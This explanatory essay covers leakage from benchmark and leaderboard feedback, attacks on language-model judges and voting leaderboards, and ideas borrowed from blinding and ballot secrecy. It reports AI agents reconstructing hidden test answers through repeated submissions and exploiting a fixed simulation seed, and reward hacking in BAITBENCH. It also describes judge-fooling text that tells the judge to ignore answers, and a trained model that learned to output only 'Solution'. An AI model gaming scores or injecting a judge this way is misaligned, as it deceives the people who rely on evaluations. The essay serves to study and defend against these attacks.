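In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring a leak by how much it helps someone guess a secret in one try. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, explains the measure, called min-entropy leakage:

leakage in bits = log₂(chance of a correct guess after the message ÷ chance before it)

A message of *b* bits can multiply this chance by at most 2^*b*. It has at most 2^*b* possible values, and the guesser has one best guess for each, so she can be right about at most 2^*b* possible secrets. Before the message, none of these was more likely than her best guess.

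Suppose a test has three yes-or-no questions and all eight answer keys are equally likely. A participant has a 1/8 chance of guessing the key. She submits "yes, yes, yes" and learns how many answers are right. This score can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it fits in two bits and can raise her chance of guessing the key to at most 4 × 1/8 = 1/2.

For two of the eight keys, she scores zero or three and can work out the whole key. For the other six, she scores one or two. Either score leaves three possible keys, so she guesses right a third of the time. Her total chance of getting the key right is 2/8 + 6/8 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is the ceiling.

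If she submits the same list again, she learns nothing from the second score and her chance is still 1/2, even though the four bits she has now received could have been enough for certainty. The ceiling depends only on the length of the messages, so we can't use it to predict how much a participant will learn from them or whether she will try to learn anything.

The ceiling can still rule out some attacks. An exact score on 4,000 questions has 4,001 possible values, so it reveals at most just under 12 bits. Being certain of the whole key therefore takes at least 335 submissions, and may take more. Changing one answer at a time takes 4,001 submissions.

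A participant can inflate her score without knowing the whole answer key. In the majority-vote attack, her score rises by 7 points even though her chance of guessing all 4,000 answers stays close to zero.

Measuring the average information in a message can hide a serious leak. Bultan compares two programs that know a secret number, say 64 bits long. One prints the whole number an eighth of the time and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last nine bits. By Shannon information, the usual average measure, the first program leaks slightly less than the second, 8.2 bits compared with 9. By min-entropy, the first program leaks 61 bits, because an observer's chance of guessing the secret rises to about one in eight.

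### Revealing less

The simplest defence is to round the scores. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop either attack on a test of ordinary size. Coarser rounding would hide the effect of changing one answer, but the majority-vote attack still works with errors of up to 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points on 4,000 questions. Even rounding that coarse could hide real differences between the leading teams.

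Limiting submissions also reduces the gain, but the gain grows only with the square root of *k*, so allowing a hundredth as many submissions still leaves a tenth of it. A limit gives honest participants less feedback, and a dishonest one may get around it by opening more accounts.

Blum and Hardt propose a rule called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. Most random lists of answers therefore reveal very little.

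With a suitable margin, the error in a participant's best reported score is very likely to be at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever strategy she uses. The number of submissions, *k*, appears only inside the logarithm, so many more submissions barely weaken the guarantee. The proof uses the same kind of counting as the min-entropy ceiling. A best score can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, which restricts how many different sequences of feedback a participant could receive.

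The Ladder's main drawback is that participants learn almost nothing about submissions that are worse or only slightly better than their previous best. For a strong guarantee, it also needs a very large test: *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that an error of 0.01 requires about a million examples. The paper also points out that a participant can defeat the rule by opening a new account for every submission.

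Later researchers found attacks that work with a single account. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes one that adds a variable to a model whenever the Ladder reports an improvement. In a test with shuffled answers, all ten variables it selected matched the answers by chance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports that a version of the majority-vote attack also works very well against the Ladder, but that adding a little random noise to the scores mostly neutralises the attack.

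These attacks are consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the formula gives an error of about 0.16 even before multiplying by the constant.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2015) introduced the reusable holdout, which is designed to answer every question a participant asks. The participant can explore a training set freely, while the tester keeps a second set, the holdout, hidden. When she asks how well an idea works, a program compares its results on the two sets. If they are close, the program returns the training result, which she could have calculated herself. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added.

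The answers are very likely to stay accurate however she chooses her questions, and the holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions. But the program can correct her only a limited number of times before the tester needs new data. The program also needs results on the training set, and a leaderboard that receives only predicted test answers doesn't have them.

### How much harm does reuse do?

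Real competitors may do much less damage than these attacks allow. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test examples and the final ranking used another 8,400. The top 50 submissions did slightly better on the final examples than on the public ones, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If teams had been exploiting the public scores, these submissions should have done worse on the final examples.

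On a yes-or-no test of the same size, one attacker with all 1,785 submissions could gain about 15 points. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts often do less harm because they use a test only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one, which is in effect the Ladder rule. This is reassuring about ordinary competitors, but the evidence comes from only one competition, whose teams averaged about nine submissions each.

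AI agents can submit far more often. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance, gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and lets them submit work repeatedly for feedback. While building it, the researchers tested a task in which an agent had to predict how fluid flows behind a cylinder. After each submission, the judge returned the size of the error on every case.

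Reporting the error on each prediction reveals much more than a single total does. If an agent predicts 10 and learns that it is off by 3, the answer must be 7 or 13, and another submission can show which. One agent made more than 400 submissions, reconstructed the hidden answers and put them in a table. The table scored 1.000, while the best submission based on a physical model scored 0.165.

Shao and colleagues treat the difference, 0.835, as score inflation. This is a rough estimate, because they did not rerun the same agent without the detailed feedback. They describe these cases as development diagnostics, not official results. They revised or excluded the affected tasks, made feedback less detailed where it could reveal answers, and limited how many submissions an agent could make and how often.

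Feedback can also leak the conditions of a test. In another *EdgeBench* task, an agent had to train a simulated robot to walk. The judge always used the same random seed (the number that sets a simulation's random features), and one agent's robot scored 301.5 on it. Over 100 other trials, the same robot averaged about 12. The researchers then switched to several hidden seeds.

Such leaks seem to be rare in existing benchmarks. Shao and colleagues classified 352 runs with misleading scores by cause and attributed none to repeated feedback. That may be partly because many benchmarks return no official score until the run ends.

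*BAITBENCH* gives some idea of what agents do when they can score themselves repeatedly. In one of its tasks, the labels are random coin flips, so an agent can consistently beat 50% only by fitting the public labels. Judges classified 16.3% of these runs as reward hacking, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks with other planted shortcuts. In the flagged coin-flip runs, the median public score was 25 points above the score on hidden data. Some of this gap may have come from agents reading the public labels directly, which they could do but were told not to.

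### Publishing the best of many attempts

A participant can also benefit from repeated scores without learning any answers, by keeping the highest one. In an *EdgeBench* task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent stopped fixing the random seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of a high score. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies were doing something similar on Chatbot Arena. On this site, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and a statistical model turns the votes into each model's score. Companies could test several variants privately and release only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Even if nobody rigs the votes, the highest of several noisy scores will tend to be too high.

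Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck mattered. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the findings and pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlap. The overlap supports its view that the copies were equally good, but a company that published only the higher score would still benefit from luck.

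The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

Part of the gap comes from what each side simulated. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, simulates identical submissions, so any gain comes from luck. Singh and colleagues simulate variants that differ in quality, so choosing the best one also brings a real improvement. That improvement depends on how much the variants differ, and LMArena objects that the researchers chose the size of that difference arbitrarily.

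The repeated submission gives a rough check on how much luck could raise a score. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. More votes would narrow the margin, so luck alone could plausibly explain LMArena's 11 points.

New votes after release would correct for luck, but not for a variant that Arena voters really do prefer. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps companies find such models. It is less clear whether they are also better outside the Arena. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and a language-model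 judge, so the result is not evidence about the Arena itself.

Private testing also gives companies more of this data. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at the AI company Cohere, collected 5.9% of the Arena's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. They say only a few companies seemed to know that they could test many variants. LMArena says it offered the option to every company as far as LMArena's capacity allowed, and that it published its policy in March 2024.

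Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants each company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. That would reduce the effect of luck, but the other variants' scores would stay private. The programmer Simon Willison objects that hiding these scores rewards companies for gaming the leaderboard and keeps the public from seeing how well the companies are doing at building useful models.

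## What lets judges favour an answer for reasons other than its quality?

Voters on Chatbot Arena are supposed to pick the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Many other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which is faster and cheaper. Both kinds of judge can favour an answer for reasons other than its quality. The answer may look thorough because it is long, it may contain text that confuses the judge, or its style may reveal which model wrote it.

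### Length and formatting

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank the answers to each question. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer, they found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. This alone does not prove bias, because longer answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the criteria. They also cite stronger evidence from an experiment by other researchers, in which some judges still gave long answers high scores after the answers had been matched with unrelated questions.

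Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Leaderboard operators try to remove these effects statistically. Chatbot Arena's scores come from a model in which the chance of A beating B depends on the difference between their strengths, *a* and *b*:

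chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena, added terms to *a* − *b*, the difference between the models' strength scores, for differences in the answers' length and in their numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The votes determine how much each term counts. Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A writes longer answers and the length term adds 0.4 in its favour. A will then win about 60% of the votes. The ordinary method would score A above B, but the adjusted method would score them equally because the length term accounts for A's extra wins. In Arena's fit to real votes, length had the largest effect and formatting mattered much less.

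In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to Arena's controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for how long an answer takes to load. None of these features measures how confident an answer sounds. Confidence is harder to count than headers, and it could easily sway a voter who doesn't know the subject.

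Adjusting for style can also remove credit that an answer earned for quality. If better models write longer answers because they have more useful things to say, adjusting for length hides part of their advantage. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with emotional tone, since positive answers may also tend to be better. Votes on ordinary answers can't separate the effect of style from that of quality, but an experiment that changed only an answer's style could.

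### Text that fools a language-model judge

An answer can also win without addressing the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built "null models" that gave the same text in reply to every question. One of their targets was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. They first tried texts that simply told the judge how good the answer was. These won less than 1% of the comparisons.

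The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above it, followed by a fake task, "Output nothing", and two empty answers that fitted the task equally well. GPT-4 tended to choose the first of two equal answers, and the text labelled that one as the null model's. Another part of the text handled cases where the benchmark showed the answers in the opposite order.

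The null model's text won 76.8% of comparisons on the benchmark's length-adjusted measure. Adding a string of near-gibberish, which the researchers had tuned on other questions, raised this to 86.5%. The best verified score for a real model at the time was 57.5%. The length adjustment helped the null model because its text was short. Without the adjustment, the version with the added string won 76.9% of comparisons.

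GPT-4 had no answer key for these comparisons, but a judge can fail even when it has one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this while training a model that was rewarded whenever a language-model judge decided that its answer matched the correct one. The model stopped solving problems and produced only short openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting.

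They then tested ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on several judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them as correct on one set of questions covering many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten strings | Most effective string |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

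The better results for o1 and Claude did not hold on every test set. On another set, o1 accepted the response "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. Asking judges to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. Judges did much better when the question was left out of their instructions and they saw only the correct answer and the response.

Zhao and colleagues also trained their own judges on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the ten strings, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human markers on ordinary answers. But a fixed list of strings is a limited test. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a search for new strings that uses a judge's own predictions of the next word. The new strings worked considerably better than the original ten against six judges with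 downloadable weights.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, lists further attacks, such as putting emojis into a harmful response so that a judge fails to recognise it as harmful. Most of the measured failures come from older or smaller models, so it is unclear how often these attacks would work on the best judges of late 2026. Current judges seem fairly consistent with one another on ordinary answers. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked 1,000 tasks for every model. The average pass rates they gave were between 62.3% and 65.4%, and they ranked the models in much the same order. However, judges that agree on honest work can still share a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

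### How recognisable is a model's writing?

Answers can reveal which model wrote them even when the models' names are hidden. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

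The clues are mostly in the choice of words, since shuffling an answer's words made little difference to the classifier's accuracy. Formatting contributes less. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% on ordinary answers to 93.0% when the researchers asked for one short paragraph and 91.4% when they asked for plain text. The classifier was still right more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the answers.

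Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier was right 59.8% of the time when choosing among four sizes of the same Qwen model, compared with 25% for guessing. It could barely distinguish answers from one model at different randomness settings.

Images have a similar problem. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a model's images for a given prompt resemble each other and differ clearly from other models' images.

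A classifier trained on thousands of examples can find clues to which model wrote an answer, but an ordinary voter may not notice them. Language models marking their own work and voters who want a particular model to win are more likely to notice these clues and act on them.

### Do models favour their own answers?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare news summaries. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time when the other was by a person or another model, and it also tended to prefer its own. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own summaries. The versions that recognised their own summaries better also favoured them more strongly.

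In another test, researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own. On the other set, the swap made no clear difference.

A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Later researchers therefore looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse. But a model that couldn't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, and might pick a wrong answer at random, whoever wrote it.

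Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated favouritism from poor judging by replacing the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. A smaller Llama model favoured its own wrong answers slightly less than other models'. Across four earlier experiments that the researchers repeated, only about half of the results remained statistically significant after this correction. Much of the apparent favouritism was therefore poor judging, although some was real.

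Ansari and colleagues tested newer models and controlled for quality in a different way. They compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven models gave the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places:

| Judge | Places by which it favoured its own answers | Own answer ranked above a rival's |
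|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually ranked that answer first too. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but they still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

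The 1.22-place gap slightly overstates how far a judge moves its own answer up. Moving one answer up pushes the others down, so outside judges who favour their own answers rank the other answers a little too low. If all eight judges were equally biased, this effect would account for an eighth of the gap, and each judge would be moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

Telling the judges who wrote each answer did not make them more biased. On 200 questions, their average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on seeing a name. A judge might recognise its own style, or it might apply the same standards when writing and marking medical answers. Doctors have not finished rating the answers, so it is also possible that a model sometimes ranks its own answer correctly and the other seven don't.

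Self-preference does not appear in every test. In *MCP-Atlas*, the Claude Opus 4.6 judge ranked the newer Claude Opus 4.7 fifth, while the Gemini judge ranked it second and the GPT judge third.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced judges' preference for their own answers by replacing a few words with synonyms, but the preference returned when they evened out differences in style more completely. They suggest that a model may also respond to its own way of thinking about a problem. A simpler precaution is to exclude the marks a model gives itself from its score. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families, since judges also favoured answers from their own family. However, the researchers could not separate this from a preference for the judge's own answers.

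### How few votes can move a leaderboard?

Someone who wants to promote a model on Chatbot Arena has to recognise its answers before voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) reports two ways to do this. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's name or maker more than 90% of the time, but the site already discarded votes on answers that named a model. An attacker could also send a prompt for which they had already collected sample answers from each model. A simple classifier that counted words could then identify the target with more than 95% accuracy on well-chosen prompts.

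The researchers simulated the attack by adding fake votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones, without touching the real site. They assumed that the attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when she thought it was present. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. A model in 129th place needed only 381 votes to rise four places, because fewer people had voted on it.

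The site chooses the models at random, so the attacker has to see about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes. A limit on daily use would slow this down considerably.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a model's ranking by voting in comparisons that don't include it. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can affect a third. For example, if the target model's closest rival loses to some other model, the rival's score falls and the target may overtake it. The attacker can therefore cast a useful vote in almost every comparison.

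When the attacker knew which models were being compared, this method raised models by about ten places on average over 20,000 comparisons, compared with about four when the attacker concentrated on the target. A few hundred votes were sometimes enough to improve a model's rank. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation with 25 models, in which the attacker had to identify the models from their answers. The average gain was about five places with access to the site's past votes and three with only its public scores.

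Adjusting the scores for length did not protect against the attacks overall. In the realistic simulation, they gained about four places on average with or without the adjustment.

Other defences did better, but determined attackers could get around them:

- Ignoring the next 200 votes from anyone who made the same choice 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. An attacker can avoid this by varying her votes.
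- A statistical test could find users whose votes differed from everyone else's. When attackers cast about a fifth of their votes normally, the test caught only 20% of them, and they lost less than 15% of their gain.
- Discarding votes that contradicted a model's established record reduced the gain from the best attacks to six or seven places under the strictest rule, compared with nine or ten under the loosest.

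Huang and colleagues worked with the site's operators to make attacks more expensive. They estimate that an attacker facing no defences would need only about $440, mostly to train the classifier. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new prompt and a new classifier for each comparison, at about $2.20 each. The 206,000 comparisons in the example would then cost about $450,000.

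That figure may be too high. Min and colleagues' classifier identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts outside its training data, so an attacker might not need a new classifier for each prompt. The site had bot detection and usage limits, and was adding logins and tests to confirm that voters were human. In January 2025 its operators knew of no attempt to rig the real leaderboard, so it is hard to say how well these measures would work against a serious attacker.

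### Checking whether blinding worked

Some medical trials check their blinding after treatment by asking patients or their assessors to guess whether the patient received the drug or the placebo. Most trials never check, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain how to summarise the guesses. The Bang index gives a separate result for each arm of the trial, such as the patients who got the drug:

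Bang index = share of the arm who guess correctly − share who guess wrongly

Suppose 100 patients received the drug. Sixty guess the drug, 20 guess the placebo and 20 don't know. The index is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. It would be 0 if patients guessed at random and 1 if they all guessed correctly. A negative index means wrong guesses outnumber right ones. Researchers often treat anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as successful blinding, though some allow 0.3, and neither limit has a firm basis.

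The older James index gives one figure for the whole trial and puts more weight on people who say they don't know. With two arms, it simplifies to:

James index = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *w* ÷ (2*e*)

Here *d* is the share of people who don't know, *w* is the share of guesses that are wrong, and *e* is the share that would be wrong if the guesses had nothing to do with the treatment. The index is 1 if nobody knows, 0 if everyone guesses correctly, and about 0.5 if everyone guesses at random. Researchers usually look for a value above 0.5.

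Suppose the same trial also had 100 patients on the placebo, of whom 40 guess the drug, 40 guess the placebo and 20 don't know. Their Bang index is 0. Over both arms, *d* is 0.2, *w* is 60 out of 160, or 0.375, and *e* is 0.5, so the James index is 0.5. This looks like random guessing, even though the patients on the drug guessed much better than chance.

The Bang index can mislead too if we look at only one arm of a trial. In a trial of acupuncture, all 42 patients who had the real treatment guessed correctly, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who had the fake treatment also thought it was real. Nearly all the patients believed they had the real treatment, so their guesses are little evidence of whether they could tell the treatments apart.

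Researchers have used these indices to compare AI with people. In a 2023 trial, cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations made by either an AI system or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. When asked which had made each interpretation, they did only slightly better than chance, with Bang indices of 0.07 for the AI and 0.09 for the sonographers.

The index can be high even when the blinding worked, because patients who recover may conclude that they had the drug. Their guess then results from the recovery and did not cause it. Asking for guesses before the treatment has had time to work avoids this problem, though patients may still guess from side effects.

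Judges could correctly identify which AI model wrote an answer from the answer's quality and the model's reputation, without noticing anything about its style. In Ansari and colleagues' rankings, Claude Opus 5 came first 69.3% of the time, so a judge who knew its reputation could always guess that Opus wrote the best answer and usually be right. To rule this out, an evaluator could ask judges to identify which model wrote each answer in a set that independent experts had rated as equally good.

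## What does the theory of secret ballots say about blind judging?

Secret ballots and blind leaderboards both withhold names, but somebody may still work out who cast a ballot or which model wrote an answer. *InterPol* (2026) points out that a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena is reliable only if this is hard to do. Cryptographers who design electronic elections have had to define exactly what it takes to hide the link between a person and a vote, and removing the name is far from enough.

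### Hiding votes from an observer

Even with a secret ballot, an election's result reveals something about how people voted. If a village of 100 votes 60 to 40, an outsider learns that any given villager probably voted with the majority. So we can't define a secret ballot as one where nobody learns anything about how anyone voted, because no election could meet that standard.

The computer scientists Stéphanie Delaune, Steve Kremer and Mark Ryan avoid this problem by comparing two elections with the same result. In one, Alice votes yes and Bob votes no. In the other, they swap votes and everyone else votes as before. The election has *ballot secrecy* if an observer can't tell which of the two took place. The count is the same in both, so any difference the observer finds must come from the procedure, such as numbered ballot papers that officials hand out in order.

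*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) uses a similar standard for privacy. An outsider must not be able to guess anyone's vote better than someone who has seen only the final count. By this standard, an election in which everybody votes Republican can be private, even though anyone who sees the count knows how everyone voted.

### Voters who want to prove how they voted

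Some voters want to give up secrecy so they can sell their votes. In a polling booth, a bribed voter can vote as she likes and lie about it, so a buyer has little reason to pay. Benaloh and Tuinstra (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that earlier electronic systems with a publicly checkable count had lost this protection, because a voter could leave with a receipt, or information that proved how she had voted. An election is *receipt-free* if a voter can't prove how she voted even when she wants to.

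A voting system can easily create a receipt by accident. Hirt and Sako (2000), in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, found one in a system that Benaloh and Tuinstra had believed to be receipt-free. Each voter had to show that her encrypted vote was a valid 0 or 1 without revealing which. To do this, she submitted a series of encrypted pairs, each with one 0 and one 1 in an order she was supposed to choose at random. The first pair contained her real vote. For each other pair, a coin toss decided whether she had to open it or show whether its order matched the first pair's.

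A voter who wanted a receipt could instead run a phrase through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of 0s and 1s, and use that string to order the pairs. The first digit would be her vote. A buyer who knew the phrase could calculate the same string and compare it with what she revealed. If the check covered 20 pairs, a false claim would pass less than once in a million times. The orders would look random to everyone else.

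Hirt and Sako's own system leaves the voter no random choices to exploit. The officials encrypt every possible vote and shuffle the list. They then privately tell the voter where each vote ended up, with a proof that convinces only her. She points to the vote she wants. This works only with a fixed list of permitted votes, because voters who can write anything on a ballot can write something that identifies it.

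### Voters under orders

A coercer can sometimes succeed without knowing how somebody voted. Juels and colleagues describe three attacks that can work even in a receipt-free election. The coercer can make a voter fill in her ballot at random, which helps him if her district favours the other party. He can order her to stay at home and then check who voted. He can also demand the secret key she votes with and use it himself.

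An election is *coercion-resistant* if the voter can disobey a coercer without him finding out. This is defined by a game in which a coin toss decides whether the voter obeys, giving the coercer her real key and not voting, or gives him a fake key and votes as she likes. The coercer then guesses which she did. The election passes if he does essentially no better than he would in an ideal election where he learned only the result.

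In the proposed system, the fake key looks real to the coercer. He can cast a ballot with it, but the officials discard that ballot without revealing whose key it was.

Even this protection depends on the other voters. Suppose the coercer has ordered one person to abstain and knows that the other 100 will vote. If the total is 101, he knows she disobeyed. If he knows that everyone else will vote Republican, a single Democratic vote must be hers. Juels and colleagues conclude that a voter is safe only if the coercer is unsure what the others will do.

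### When the result reveals the votes

In many places, the list of who voted is public. If all ten people who voted in person in a precinct chose the same candidate, anyone can look up their names and know how they voted, however well the procedure hid individual ballots. If a group of 20 splits 19 to 1, the one dissenter knows how the other 19 voted.

Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, give a formula for how many votes a unanimous result will reveal, on average, in a group of *N* voters:

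expected votes revealed = *N* × (*w*₁^*N* + *w*₂^*N* + …)

Here *w*₁ is the chance that a voter supports the first candidate, *w*₂ the second, and so on. If 70% of people support one of two candidates, the formula gives 0.85 revealed votes in a group of five but less than 0.01 in a group of 22. The risk therefore comes mainly from reporting results for very small groups.

In Maricopa County, Arizona, 2,089,563 people voted in the 2020 general election. Results by precinct alone would have revealed how 19 of them voted in at least one contest. The county also divides each precinct's results by method of voting, which raises the number to 1,088. Publishing every anonymous ballot would raise it to 3,492, or 0.17% of voters.

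Totals reveal much more when some votes count for more than others. Votes are weighted this way in DAOs, online organisations whose members usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. If Alice's vote counts as 1.2 and everyone else's counts as 1, she must have voted for the side whose total ends in .2. If she and Bob voted for different sides and then swapped votes, the totals would change, so this election lacks ballot secrecy however well the officials encrypt the ballots.

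Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, tried to reconstruct the individual ballots in 3,844 past DAO votes. The ballots were public, but the researchers used only the totals and each member's weight. They identified at least one member's choice in 81.0% of the votes and everyone's in 29.2%. They propose adding random noise to the totals while still announcing the right winner, much as a leaderboard can add noise to its scores. The noise helps little when a few members hold most of the tokens.

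### Rankings that work as signatures

In some elections, voters rank the candidates. A vote buyer can tell each seller to put his candidate first and to arrange the others in an order that nobody else is likely to choose. If officials publish every ranking, the buyer can check whether that order appears.

This trick is called the Italian attack. *On privacy and anonymity in electronic and non electronic voting* (Di Cosmo, 2007) reports that people used a technique of this kind in Italy more than twenty years earlier. *Coercion-Resistant tallying for STV voting* (Teague, Ramchen and Naish, 2008) notes that an Australian Senate election typically has about 70 candidates. The number of ways to rank 70 candidates has 101 digits, so a vote buyer could give every voter in the country a different ranking.

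With fewer candidates, the attack is often impractical. Six candidates allow 720 complete rankings, or 13,326 if voters can leave any places blank and officials report where the blanks are. Williams, Baltz and Stewart (2024), in *Votes Can Be Confidently Bought in Some Ranked Ballot Elections*, examined 36 instant-runoff elections, in which voters rank candidates to elect one winner. In the median election, voters had used almost 98% of the possible rankings, leaving few that would identify anyone. But the researchers expected at least a third to go unused in several contests for important city offices. They found no evidence that anyone has bought votes this way in instant-runoff elections.

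Keeping the full rankings secret doesn't always solve the problem. Officials eliminate the weakest candidates one by one, pass their votes to each voter's next choice, and often publish the running totals. If eliminating candidate A adds nothing to candidate B's total, the buyer knows that no voter had B next in line after A. A seller who promised him that order must have voted differently. Teague and colleagues therefore propose counting encrypted votes and publishing much less about each step.

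### A swap test for AI judging

None of these election papers discusses AI judges, but an evaluator could adapt the definition of ballot secrecy into a *swap test*. She gives two systems the same task and tosses a coin to decide whose output comes first. A guesser who knows which two systems took part and has studied samples from each then sees both outputs and says which system wrote which. If nothing in the outputs reveals which system wrote them, he will be right about half the time. With 400 pairs, luck alone would rarely move his score more than 5 percentage points from 50%.

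On Chatbot Arena, voters write the prompts, so they can choose ones that make a model easy to recognise. They are more like a coercer who gives instructions than an observer who only watches. A swap test for such a site should therefore let the guesser write the prompts too.

The guesser has an easier job than a real voter in one respect, because he knows which two systems he is comparing. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models on the live site at about 300. But a voter who wants to help one model needs to recognise only that one. It is safer for the test to overestimate how well voters can do this than to underestimate it.

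Perfect anonymity is probably impossible. Huang and colleagues assume that two different models never have exactly the same distribution of responses to a prompt. If so, a good enough guesser can always beat 50%, if only slightly. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much damage a given level of recognition could do.

### What recognition adds to a rating

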